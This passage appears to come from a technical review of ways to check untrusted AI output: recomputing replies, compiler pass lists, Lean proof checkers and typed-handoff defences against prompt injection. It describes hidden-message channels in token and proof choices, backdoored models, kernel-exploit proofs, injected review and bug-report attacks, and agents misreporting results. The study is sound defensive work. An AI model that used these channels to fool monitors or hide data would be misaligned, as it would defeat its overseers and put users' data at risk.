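OLMoE and Qwen3-30B produced more mismatches when run honestly, which made the attacker harder to detect. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their parts. A small rounding difference may change which parts a token goes through, and so have a larger effect on the result. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis, since four models are too few to separate the effect of the design from other differences.

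The fast leak from Qwen3-30B sent about 2,100 bits in 250 replies. That is a negligible part of a terabyte but enough for 16 encryption keys of 128 bits each.

The tested attacks also relied on the service returning the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which the accomplice needed to decode the message. Some leading companies do not provide these probabilities. Withholding them would stop the tested attacks, but not a slower code that the accomplice could read from the text alone.

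The 1% limit on false alarms holds only if the replies used to estimate q resemble those that come later. A change in the users' prompts, the hardware or the serving software can make the estimate wrong. The server must also be free of attackers while the company collects those replies, or the thief's mismatches would count as normal.

### What a matching reply does not prove

A matching reply shows that the approved model could have produced that text from the recorded input and seed, but not that the text is harmless. The verification server runs the same weights on the same input, so it reproduces any bad behaviour the model has learned. If training has taught a model to hide users' passwords in its choice of words, the trusted copy will produce the same words and the reply will pass. The bland opening sentences that Roger and Greenblatt taught a model to use as codes for election years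 would also pass.

Recomputation also fails to detect prompt injection. If a web page contains an instruction to recommend a fraudulent product, the page is part of the recorded input, so the trusted copy follows the instruction too. Factual errors go undetected because the trusted copy reproduces them. The approved model is in effect part of the trusted computing base, so this design protects against a hijacked server but not against an untrusted model.

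Paraphrasing can disrupt a hidden code from either the model's training or a hijacked server, but it changes the text and does not show who wrote the original. Recomputing shows where the text came from and leaves its quality intact, but it may let more hidden information through. Its limit of 0.086 bits per token is roughly 20 bits per kilobyte of English, compared with about 3 for most codes after paraphrasing. However, the recomputing limit is a ceiling for any attack, while the paraphrasing figure was measured on particular codes.

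A company that both recomputed and paraphrased replies would have to check each reply before paraphrasing it, because the seed can be used to predict only the original words. It would also have to run the paraphraser on a machine the attacker does not control, or the attacker could hide a new message in the paraphrase.

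## Code and proofs rebuilt by compilers and proof checkers

In trusted editing, a weaker model that developers trust revises a stronger model's code before anyone uses it. Like a paraphraser, the weaker model has to judge text that it may not fully understand. Compilers and proof checkers follow exact rules, so they do not need this judgement. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and a proof checker tests whether each step of a mathematical proof follows from earlier ones. Both can process work from a model far more capable than any that developers trust.

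### A list of steps for the compiler

Compilers also optimise programs, which means making them faster or smaller without changing what they do. LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, does this in passes, each of which makes one kind of change, such as removing calculations whose results the program never uses. The order matters because one pass can create or destroy opportunities for another, and the best order varies from program to program. LLVM's -Oz setting, which makes programs smaller, applies the same list of passes to every program.

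Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Compiler Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to choose the compiler's optimization passes. The model reads a piece of code and writes a list of passes, which the ordinary compiler applies. The list is c(x) and the compiler is the rebuilder. A bad list gives a bigger or slower program, but the program still does what the original code does, provided the compiler is correct.

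The training data consisted of a million functions (small pieces of a program), each paired with the best list an automatic search had found. That search compiled each function 37,000 times on average. On 100,000 new functions, the model's lists reduced the number of instructions by about 3.0% compared with -Oz, with no trial compilations. A search reduced the number by about 5.0% but needed 2.5 billion compilations.

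The model's list did worse than -Oz on 526 functions. This is easy to fix by counting the instructions in both results and keeping the smaller one. When Cummins and colleagues did this, trying -Oz wherever the model had suggested something else, the improvement rose to 3.5% but required 5,721 extra compilations.

The lists typically had up to nine passes, chosen from 122. Cummins and colleagues estimated that there were about 10¹⁸ possible lists, so a list can carry log₂(10¹⁸) ≈ 60 bits. That is far more than the three bits in the meeting invitation, and a model could hide a short message in the finished program through its choice of list. It could not use the list to add a back door, because a correct compiler produces a program that does the same thing whichever list it is given.

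LLVM's optimiser has over a million lines of code, all of it in the trusted computing base. Programmers mostly use a few standard lists of optimisation passes, so an unusual order may trigger a bug that nobody has noticed. An untrusted model could choose such an order on purpose. Developers could allow only well-tested lists, but they would lose some of the improvement from letting the model choose.

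Meta followed this work with larger models. *Meta Large Language Model Compiler* (2024) describes training them to imitate the compiler. Given some code and a list of passes, a model predicts the resulting code and its size. The models had 7 or 13 billion parameters and were trained on 546 billion tokens of low-level code. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), they achieved 77% of the improvement that a search could find. The 2023 model achieved 60%, although it worked with an older version of LLVM.

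More recent systems let the model test its suggestions. In *Compiler-R1* (2025), an AI agent proposes a list of passes and measures the result with a tool. If the list does not beat -Oz, the agent runs a search, and if that fails too, it recommends -Oz. The agent in *AwareCompiler* (2025) also measures the result of its list before giving a final answer. *ECCO* (2026) optimizes for speed rather than size, and its prompt instructs the model to choose only from the more than 100 passes it provides.

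An untrusted model may ignore such a prompt, so the restriction is guaranteed only if the program that receives the list rejects every name the prompt doesn't allow. A trusted program should also compare the result with -Oz, since a dishonest agent could misreport its measurements.

### When the model writes the optimised code

Cummins and colleagues also trained their model to write the optimised code itself. About 91% of this code compiled, and 70% matched the compiler's own output character for character. Meta's models also learned to translate assembly code, which is close to what a processor runs, back into LLVM's intermediate form. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* reports that the round trip back to assembly code succeeded 45% of the time and produced an exact match 14% of the time.

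The model adds nothing when its code matches the compiler's. It is most useful when it finds an improvement the compiler misses, and then somebody has to check that the new code does the same thing as the old code.

Suppose a program stores x in eight bits, which can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255 and start again from 0 after that. A model replaces (x × 2) ÷ 2 with x. The two agree for every x up to 127, so tests with small numbers pass. But if x is 200, doubling it gives 400, which the computer stores as 400 − 256 = 144, and halving that gives 72 instead of 200.

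An equivalence checker has to cover every possible input. Here it could try all 256 values, but two 64-bit inputs have 2¹²⁸ combinations, so practical checkers analyze the formulas instead. No algorithm can decide whether two programs are equivalent in every case, and a checker will sometimes fail to give an answer. A cautious design then uses the compiler's version, which loses the improvement but keeps the program correct.

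The idea is older than language models. *Can Large Language Models Recover Semantic Optimization Opportunities That Compilers Miss?* (2026) cites a 2000 paper by Necula on translation validation, which means checking each of a compiler's translations instead of trusting the compiler. *WarmTuner* (2026) cites a more recent project, LLM-VeriOpt, which used verification to guide the training of a model that optimises code.

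Developers can also ask for a proof that a single program has some property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Because these proofs are about the compiled code, a compiler bug cannot undermine them. They cover only the properties that someone chose to state, so a library can satisfy those properties and still give wrong answers.

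*Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* objected that an AI model that keeps rewriting a program would need a new proof for every version. That objection is weaker now that a model can write many of those proofs. But someone still has to check them and decide what they should prove.

### From a script to an explicit proof

Many AI-written proofs use Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author states a theorem and usually writes a script of commands called tactics, such as "simplify this expression" or "try every case". A program called the elaborator runs the script and produces a proof term, a fully explicit version of the proof. The kernel, a much smaller program, then checks the term.

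Lean treats every statement as a type and every proof of it as a value of that type, so checking a proof is a kind of type checking. In course slides from VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, the proof term for "there is a whole number whose square is 4" is a pair consisting of the number 2 and a proof that 2² = 4. Lean's kernel computes 2², gets 4 and accepts the proof. If the script had supplied 3, the kernel would have got 9 and rejected the proof.

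Most theorems need much longer terms, but even a short term can require a lot of computation to check. The lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* prove 2 + 2 = 4 with a term that has only a few parts, because the kernel does the arithmetic while checking it. Lean's simplification tactic, by contrast, builds long chains of explicit steps.

The book *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. Even if the elaborator is large, complicated and full of bugs, a false theorem won't pass as long as the kernel rejects bad terms. An untrusted model can therefore write the proof script, and even invent new tactics, without anyone having to understand how it found the proof.

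### The proof that VP ≠ VNP

In November 2026 Anthropic released a Lean proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with n rows, both are sums of n! products, far too many to calculate one by one. The determinant has a shortcut whose number of steps is at most some fixed power of n.

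Claude proved that the permanent has no such shortcut if the only operations are addition and multiplication. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the minimum number of operations as

2^Ω((log n)^(4/3))

The symbol Ω means "at least some constant times". Any fixed power nᵏ equals 2^(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k log n, however large k is. So the number of operations grows faster than any power of n.

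*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) describes a release made up of a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files. Because Lean's kernel had checked the proof, mathematicians could rely on the result without first reading all of those lines, but they still had to read the statement and the definitions it uses, such as what counts as an operation.

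They also had to distinguish the theorem, VP ≠ VNP, from the similarly named P ≠ NP, or they would draw a false conclusion from a correct proof. The P versus NP problem, the most famous open problem in computer science, is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Fortnow explains that VP ≠ VNP does not settle that problem, or even a weaker version of it, because ordinary computers can do more than add and multiply.

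Lean also requires steps that people leave out. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a well-known proof about randomised algorithms that needs nᵏ × 2⁻ⁿ to be less than 1. With k = 2, this fails when n is 2, 3 or 4. Nobody mentions such short inputs on paper, but they need a separate argument in Lean. The proof also assumes that combining the answers of a fast program with a few simple operations is still fast, which Fortnow calls painfully obvious, yet very complicated to prove in Lean. Current models can handle such difficulties. OpenAI released a Lean proof of another theorem about complexity classes while Fortnow was still working on the post.

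### Statements that mean something else

The Lean kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, warns that the kernel cannot check whether that statement is the one people had in mind.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A careless author might write this for all of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove it would immediately discover the mistake.

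A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built an example from the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so 6 − 20 = 0. Suppose the formal statement says that for every even number N from 6 up there are primes p and q with

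(p + q) − N = 0

In ordinary arithmetic this means that p + q = N. In Lean, p = 3 and q = 3 satisfy it for every N, because 6 − N is always 0. Six different kernels accepted Karazoupis's proof, which used no extra axioms. Karazoupis then checked 999,998 even numbers with exact arithmetic and found that the pair was wrong for all of them except 6.

A person who knows Lean can find this error by reading a few lines, but statements in advanced mathematics can depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Xena mentions a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Lean's main library. A theorem classifying the finite simple groups, an important family of algebraic objects, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. An error in any of these definitions could change what the statement means.

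Sometimes the Lean code proves a different theorem from the accompanying paper. OpenAI published a large collection of mathematics in October 2026, and Xena found that about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code lacked a formal statement of the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) describes a similar gap in a result that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in October. Their models had disproved a 27-year-old conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced. Anthropic used copies of the models that wrote the proof to compare its Lean version with the printed one, so the comparison was not independent.

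Even when the statement is right, the Lean proof may follow a different route from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. A model that has to produce a Lean proof succeeds when Lean accepts it, so the model is free to change the argument. If it does, the Lean theorem is still proved, but Lean has not checked the reasoning in the written proof. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that a faithful translation must resolve the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing, and that no algorithm can do this reliably.

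### Assumptions that prove anything

A proof can also rest on assumptions that its author has added. Lean allows new axioms, which are statements that the kernel accepts without proof, and a single bad one can make every theorem provable. Suppose an author adds the axiom that dividing by a number undoes multiplying by it:

(a × b) ÷ b = a

The author has forgotten to exclude b = 0. With b = 0 and a = 1, the axiom says that 0 ÷ 0 = 1. With b = 0 and a = 2, it says that 0 ÷ 0 = 2. It follows that 1 = 2. Now let Q be any statement at all, such as "there are only ten prime numbers":

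1. Since 1 = 2, the statement "1 = 2 or Q" is true.
2. Ordinary arithmetic proves that 1 is not equal to 2.
3. Therefore Q is true.

Replacing Q with "not Q" in the same three steps proves that Q is false. The kernel accepts both proofs because each step follows from the axiom.

Lean has a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem. According to the Lean Language Reference, an ordinary proof should use at most three standard axioms. The list also shows whether a proof is unfinished, because authors can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean records it as an axiom. The list is worth checking because Lean displays blue tick marks next to a proved theorem even if an earlier result it depends on contains a "sorry".

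The command does not help if the contradiction is in the theorem itself. An author could leave out the axiom and state the theorem as "if division always undoes multiplication, then there are only ten prime numbers". The statement is true and has a valid proof, and the list of axioms looks normal. Only someone who reads the condition will notice that nothing can satisfy it.

Trusting a proof checked by Lean also means assuming that Lean's own rules are free of contradictions. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) builds on earlier work that compared these rules with the standard axioms of set theory plus an assumption that certain very large infinite sets exist. Lean's rules are free of contradictions exactly when that extended set theory is. Most mathematicians would accept that it is, but nobody can prove it without assuming something at least as strong.

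### Checking a proof from an untrusted author

The Lean manual treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious. A tactic is a program, so building someone else's proof can run harmful code, which could change how Lean displays or interprets the theorem.

Lean's developers therefore wrote a tool called comparator. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, a person who wants a proof first writes the statement in their own file. The tool builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox and exports it as text. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the proof establishes the same statement, with the same definitions, and uses only permitted axioms. Finally, the kernel checks the proof.

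Comparator's export step resembles the pictures that Dangerzone takes of a PDF. In January 2026, James Hanson found that a malformed number could make Lean accept an invalid proof (Hanson, 2026, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*). Two other checking tools loaded the proof as Lean had stored it, with the malformed number, and accepted it. Comparator wrote the proof out as text and read it back. The text contained an ordinary number, so the proof no longer worked and comparator rejected it.

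Apart from this step, a proof checker only accepts or rejects a proof and does not rebuild it. It still belongs with these designs because people who only need to know whether a theorem is true do not have to use the proof. They keep the statement they wrote themselves, and the only thing they receive from the untrusted model's work is one bit that records whether the kernel accepted the proof. Unlike a filter, the checker also rejects everything it cannot verify.

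The channel carries much more information if people read the proof or train another model on it. A theorem usually has many valid proofs, and the choice among them can carry a hidden message or, as with the owl-loving teacher, a trait. The kernel accepts any valid proof, so it doesn't filter these out.

The channel also carries more than one bit when the person asking leaves part of the statement for the model to fill in. Suppose a file has blanks for an answer A and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is true exactly when A is. The person expects "true" or "false", but Lean accepts any statement as A, so a model can answer with the hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator's documentation warns that someone must always inspect such answers separately.

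### A false proof that passed two checkers

All of this depends on the kernel being correct. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The disproof contained no "sorry", but it relied on a kernel bug. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the bug made it possible to prove any theorem, even under comparator.

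The false proof also passed nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains how. The kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but the version that accepted the proof was a week old and had an unrelated bug that let an expression in the proof through. An up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. The developers had a fix for the kernel an hour after receiving the bug report.

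The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's kernel does too much. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) argues that a system should start from very few rules and derive everything else from them. Complicated features would then lie outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot produce a false theorem. The bug supports this view, since it was in the code for a complicated kind of definition that other systems derive from simpler rules.

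Paulson also doubts the value of storing proofs for a second program to check, and knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. An OpenAI researcher had used a cybersecurity AI to search Lean's kernel for more bugs, and nanoda caught every one it found. These bugs came from a deliberate search rather than from a proof that someone had put forward, but they show that two checkers can fail in different places.

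A mistake outside the kernel can also mislead people. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a bug in how Lean extracts pieces of text. The bug made Lean show its blue tick marks next to a nonsensical proof of the theorem, although the kernel was sound. Someone who relies on the tick marks trusts far more code than the kernel.

### More kernels and outside checks

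Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that checks a project with the official kernel and four others. One, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, as long as the set theory behind Lean's logic is consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner.

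An AI model has helped write a program that checks AI models' proofs. The proof about con-leche had to pass the official kernel, which makes this less circular, though a bug in that kernel could still have let a faulty proof through. Con-leche could also go wrong if the compiler that built it has a bug, so Breitner used AI to translate it into another programming language, Rust, with a proof that the translation uses the same method. The same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

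The extra safety takes little time for projects of moderate size. Con-leche checks Lean's main library, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds.

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people who wanted to check the proof turned to con-leche. A public collection now contains 36 checkers. The extra checkers mainly guard against AI agents trying to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked to, which Breitner has not yet seen.

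The size of AI-written proofs may become a bigger obstacle than bugs. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. When Anthropic asked the Xena blog's author to look at it, the blogger's own computer ran out of memory. The blogger could compile the proof only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, so this outside check depended on Anthropic's hardware. De Moura mentions another project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says that the current way of running independent checkers will not work at that scale.

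## Typed values in place of free text

Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can take a single bit from an untrusted proof. An AI assistant that handles email usually needs more than one bit, because it has to find out what the messages are about. Any of those messages may contain an instruction from an attacker.

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two language models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, for example to send email or delete files. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Willison assumes that an attacker may take over the quarantined model at any moment, so the privileged model must never read the quarantined model's output.

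### Sealed variables

An ordinary program, the controller, carries results between the two models. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only the name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller sends the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
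3. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user, and the controller fills in the text.

The privileged model decides where each sealed variable goes but cannot see its contents. If an email contains an instruction to delete the user's files, only a model that cannot delete anything will read it.

The user still sees the quarantined model's output, however. If that model is hijacked, it could write a summary containing a link with private data in its address, and clicking the link would send the data to the attacker. Willison would therefore show only links to approved sites. Even without a link, the summary could ask the user to copy a block of scrambled text and paste it into a website. Willison called the proposal "pretty bad", partly because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that lets raw text reach the privileged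 model would also undo the protection.

*ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing systems of several AI agents, describes a two-model defence that doesn't follow Willison's rule, because the privileged model reads a summary written by the quarantined model. The raw text never reaches the privileged model, but a hijacked quarantined model can put a new instruction in the summary, so this defence gives no guarantee.

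### When the next action depends on the message

Costa and colleagues divide tasks by whether one fixed series of actions would work regardless of the data. Sending the three latest emails to a colleague always takes the same two actions. If the task is instead to add a meeting to the calendar when one of those emails requests it, the actions depend on whether there is such a request. The privileged model cannot check this if the emails stay in sealed variables.

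Costa and colleagues sorted the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of tests for AI agents in simulated workplaces, and found that the right actions depended on the data in 5% of the office tasks but 44% of the banking tasks.

In the proposed solution, the quarantined model reveals one bit to the privileged model, which is true if there is a meeting request and false if there isn't. If the bit is true, the quarantined model puts the date and the guests in a sealed variable, which the privileged model passes to the calendar. An attacker can still create a false meeting, but cannot turn the request into an order to forward the user's mail.

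Willison had allowed a similar exception for sorting text into fixed categories, since a program can check that the answer is one of those categories. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their experiments because most AgentDojo tasks did not need them.

### Four permitted types

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, turned this exception into a general method, which they revised in 2026. The quarantined agent may send the privileged agent only four types of value:

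- whole numbers
- decimals
- true or false
- an item from a fixed list that the designers wrote in advance

The quarantined agent can send several typed values together, which Jacob and colleagues call a handoff. It must keep any free text to itself or send it in a sealed variable. Anything may be sent to the quarantined agent, because it cannot act on what it receives. If the handoff is empty, the design is the same as Willison's original pattern.

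Jacob and colleagues enforce the types with structured outputs, a feature of most commercial models that forces an answer into a given format. This feature is part of the trusted computing base unless the controller rechecks each value.

### A product review becomes two scores

The first example is an agent that shops online. It needs reviews to judge a product's quality, but anyone can write one, and a review may contain an instruction to leave the page. The quarantined agent therefore reads each review and returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. That allows 11 × 11 = 121 combinations, so each review can pass at most log₂(121) ≈ 6.9 bits to the shopping agent.

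The privileged agent uses the median of each score and the number of reviews. The median is the middle value when the scores are in order, and one extreme score barely moves it. Suppose nine reviews have support scores of

3, 6, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10.

The nine reviews have a median score of 8 and an average of about 7.6. If an attacker changes the 10 to a 0, the average falls to 6.4 but the median is still 8. The attacker would need to control five of the nine reviews to set the median at will.

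This protection depends on the quarantined model reading each review separately. If it read all nine together, a single malicious review could change its scores for the other eight. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to web pages and starts the quarantined model afresh for each piece of text.

The privileged agent still reads the rest of the product page as ordinary text. On a site where sellers write their own descriptions, the design would stop a malicious reviewer but not a malicious seller.

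### An email thread becomes a list of times

The second example is an agent that arranges meetings by email and has access to the user's calendar. The person it is emailing might try to make it reveal what is in the calendar. The quarantined agent reads the email thread and returns a list of suggested times, each chosen from a fixed set of one-hour slots. With nine slots a day for seven days, each suggestion carries log₂(63) ≈ 6.0 bits.

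The privileged agent compares the times with the calendar and accepts one or proposes others. A separate model, isolated from the quarantined agent, writes the reply. A sealed variable holds the meeting's description and location, which go into the calendar once the two people agree on a time.

That last step needs care because the calendar now contains text from the other person, and the privileged agent will read the calendar when it arranges the next meeting. Unless the controller keeps the description sealed, an instruction in it could reach the privileged agent.

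### A bug report becomes file and line numbers

The third example is an agent that repairs software. On a public project anyone can report a bug, and a malicious report might ask the agent to add a back door. Suppose an honest report complains that a program prints the wrong year for dates before 1970. The defended version works in five steps:

1. The quarantined agent reads the report and explores the code. It chooses one of 52 bug categories, such as "incorrect conversion between data representations", and one of three sizes of repair. It then lists suspicious regions of code, giving each one a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as the likely source of the bug.
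2. An ordinary program replaces each file number with the file's name.
3. A planner that has seen only this handoff and a clean copy of the code writes three repair plans in plain English.
4. A quarantined judge that has seen the bug report compares the plans and returns the number of the best one, which carries log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 bits.
5. The privileged agent receives the handoff and the chosen plan, and writes the repair.

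The plans are free text, but their author never saw the bug report, so an attacker can influence them only through the values in the handoff.

### Three experiments

Jacob and colleagues compared each defended agent with an ordinary one. For shopping, they used WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products, and gave the agents each of 500 requests five times. A request counted as a success if the agent earned full marks for its purchase in three of the five attempts. The attack was an instruction to go back, placed at the end of one review of the right product with a warning that the product was illegal. The attack succeeded if an agent that normally chose the product visited its page and then chose something else.

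The scheduling experiment used 100 simulated pairs of people, with a marker phrase in the description of every event in their calendars. The agent succeeded if it found a time when both people were free. The attacker asked for the calendar's contents and succeeded if the marker phrase appeared in any of the agent's emails.

The bug-fixing experiment used 180 real bug reports from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. A repair succeeded if it passed the benchmark's tests, and an attack succeeded if the agent created an unrelated file that the attacker had asked for. The first two experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the third used the newer GPT-5.2.

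| Task | Task success, ordinary agent | Task success, defended agent | Attack success, ordinary agent | Attack success, defended agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The gains in shopping and scheduling were three requests out of 500 and one meeting out of 100, so they are probably due to chance. In bug fixing, successful repairs fell from 123 to 81.

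The shopping result does not show whether two scores preserve what a careful shopper would want to know from reviews. WebShop has no reviews of its own, so GPT-4o wrote some for the experiment. WebShop grades agents on matching the requested features and price, so an agent could get full marks while learning very little from the reviews.

The zeros are expected from the design, and Jacob and colleagues ran the attacks mainly to confirm them. They used the same attack texts against both kinds of agent and did not try texts written to produce dishonest scores or misleading line numbers, which they consider a separate problem from prompt injection.

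### Why bug fixing lost so much

Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the importance of ordinary language in bug reports. In the date example, the privileged agent receives the bug's rough location and its type, but not the fact that the error affects only dates before 1970 or the output the program should have printed. The tests are likely to check both of these missing details.

The quarantined agent's attempted repair may be correct, but it cannot pass to the privileged agent because it is free text. The judge sees the repair but can use it only to choose among the three plans, which doesn't help if all three are based on a wrong diagnosis of the bug.

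Letting some text through restores the lost performance. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes a system in which one agent reads the bug report and another changes the code. At each step, the first agent may send the second a hint of up to 100 characters. They tested this system with GPT-5.2 on 232 reports from the same benchmark, along with a version in which the agents could not communicate.

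| What reaches the agent that changes the code | Task success | Task success of an ordinary agent in the same study | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 61.2% | 0% |
| A typed handoff | 45.0% | 68.3% | 0% |
| Hints of up to 100 characters | 62.5% | 61.2% | 0%, or 4.7% with attacks tailored to the design |

The studies used different selections of reports, so the typed handoff is only roughly comparable with the other two rows. Still, a gap of 23 percentage points in one study and none in the other suggests that a few words about the bug are more useful than its exact location.

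Allowing hints gives up the guarantee. Hu and colleagues instead rely on short injections rarely persuading a strong model, and they have another model screen each hint. When they optimised malicious hints and made the first agent copy them out, the second agent carried out the attacker's request in 11 of the 232 cases. They reran those 11 cases five times each and the attack never worked again. Success therefore seems to depend on luck, but an attacker who can post many bug reports can keep trying.

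### Whether numbers can carry instructions

Jacob and colleagues argue that a number cannot contain a command, because a command needs some free text. The argument is convincing for a single number, such as a review score of 7, but less so for a long list, which can encode text. If 1 stands for A, 2 for B and so on, the list 19, 20, 15, 16 spells "STOP", and language models can read simple codes like this. Jacob and colleagues therefore limit the length of lists.

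A limit on length is not enough if each number can be any size. A 100-digit whole number can encode 50 letters at two digits each. The controller should therefore also reject file numbers that do not exist and line numbers beyond the end of the file, and limit the number of digits in a decimal.

Even with these limits, the bug-fixing handoff can carry a fair amount of information. In a project with 4,096 files of 4,096 lines each, the file number, first line and last line take up to 12 bits each and the role takes 3, so a region can carry up to 39 bits. Ten regions can carry up to 390 bits, as much as 82 characters of lower-case text, which is only slightly shorter than one of Hu's hints.

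The handoff is safer than a hint mainly because the privileged agent receives file names and line numbers, which it has no reason to decode as letters. Jacob and colleagues designed it to defend against an outside attacker, and it does that well. It would be a poor defence if both agents ran on the same model and that model had harmful aims, because the two copies might recognise the same code in those names and numbers.

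Fixed lists are safe only if someone trustworthy writes the items. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a proposal to show a coding agent only the formal description of outside software, with function names limited to 30 characters. Willison doubts that this limit is low enough, since a creative attacker could write a function name that reads like a destructive command.

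### False values of the right type

A hijacked quarantined agent can give every review of a good product a 0. It can also report a security flaw in working code, and the privileged agent may then break the code while trying to repair it. Jacob and colleagues say their design guarantees a safe repair, but the guarantee protects only against injected instructions. They acknowledge that the method does not prevent deception.

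*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses designs of this kind with computer-checked proofs. In Dongol's formalization, an injection into the quarantined model can only corrupt its answers, but a corrupted answer may depend on anything that model has read, including secrets. Suppose the quarantined model reads an attacker's email and the user's private notes, and the agent replies to the email only if the answer is "true". The attacker can make the answer depend on the notes and learn one bit from whether a reply arrives. The scheduling agent reduces this risk because its quarantined part reads the emails but not the calendar.

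A false answer does the most damage when the agent is choosing what to act on. Nikolić and colleagues describe an agent that searches several software projects for the one its user means. An attacker writes a project description that makes the quarantined model return "true" for the wrong project, which the agent then changes. The researchers suggest checking all the candidates in parallel and treating more than one "true" as a sign of tampering. The quarantined model processes each description separately, so the attacker's description cannot change the answer for the genuine project.

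### The work of designing a schema

Someone has to choose a schema, the set of fields and allowed values, for each handoff, and the right choice differs from task to task. Jacob and colleagues set aside 52 bug reports for development and needed considerable testing before they settled on theirs. Leaving out a useful field would mean fewer successful repairs, while including an unnecessary one would give an attacker more room. They would like future work to automate schema design.

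Nikolić and colleagues avoid fixed schemas by letting the agent choose the type when it needs an answer. Their web agent sees each page with the untrusted parts covered by labels such as "user comment". It can ask the quarantined model any question about a covered part, and it specifies whether the answer should be a true/false value, a number, a date or an item from a list. The agent writes the list without seeing the untrusted text, so the items are trustworthy.

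The tests of this approach covered 100 tasks across ten websites built for the purpose. The defended agents did about as well as ordinary ones and cost between 5% and 84% more to run. On GitLab, a real platform for software projects, the defended agents failed at tasks that needed an answer in words, such as identifying which new feature a user had requested. Letting the agent read text that the user had approved solved this, but people may again stop reading what they approve.

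The flexible method also has a less visible drawback. Each answer carries few bits, but the agent can ask as many questions as it likes, so the total information passed can grow large.

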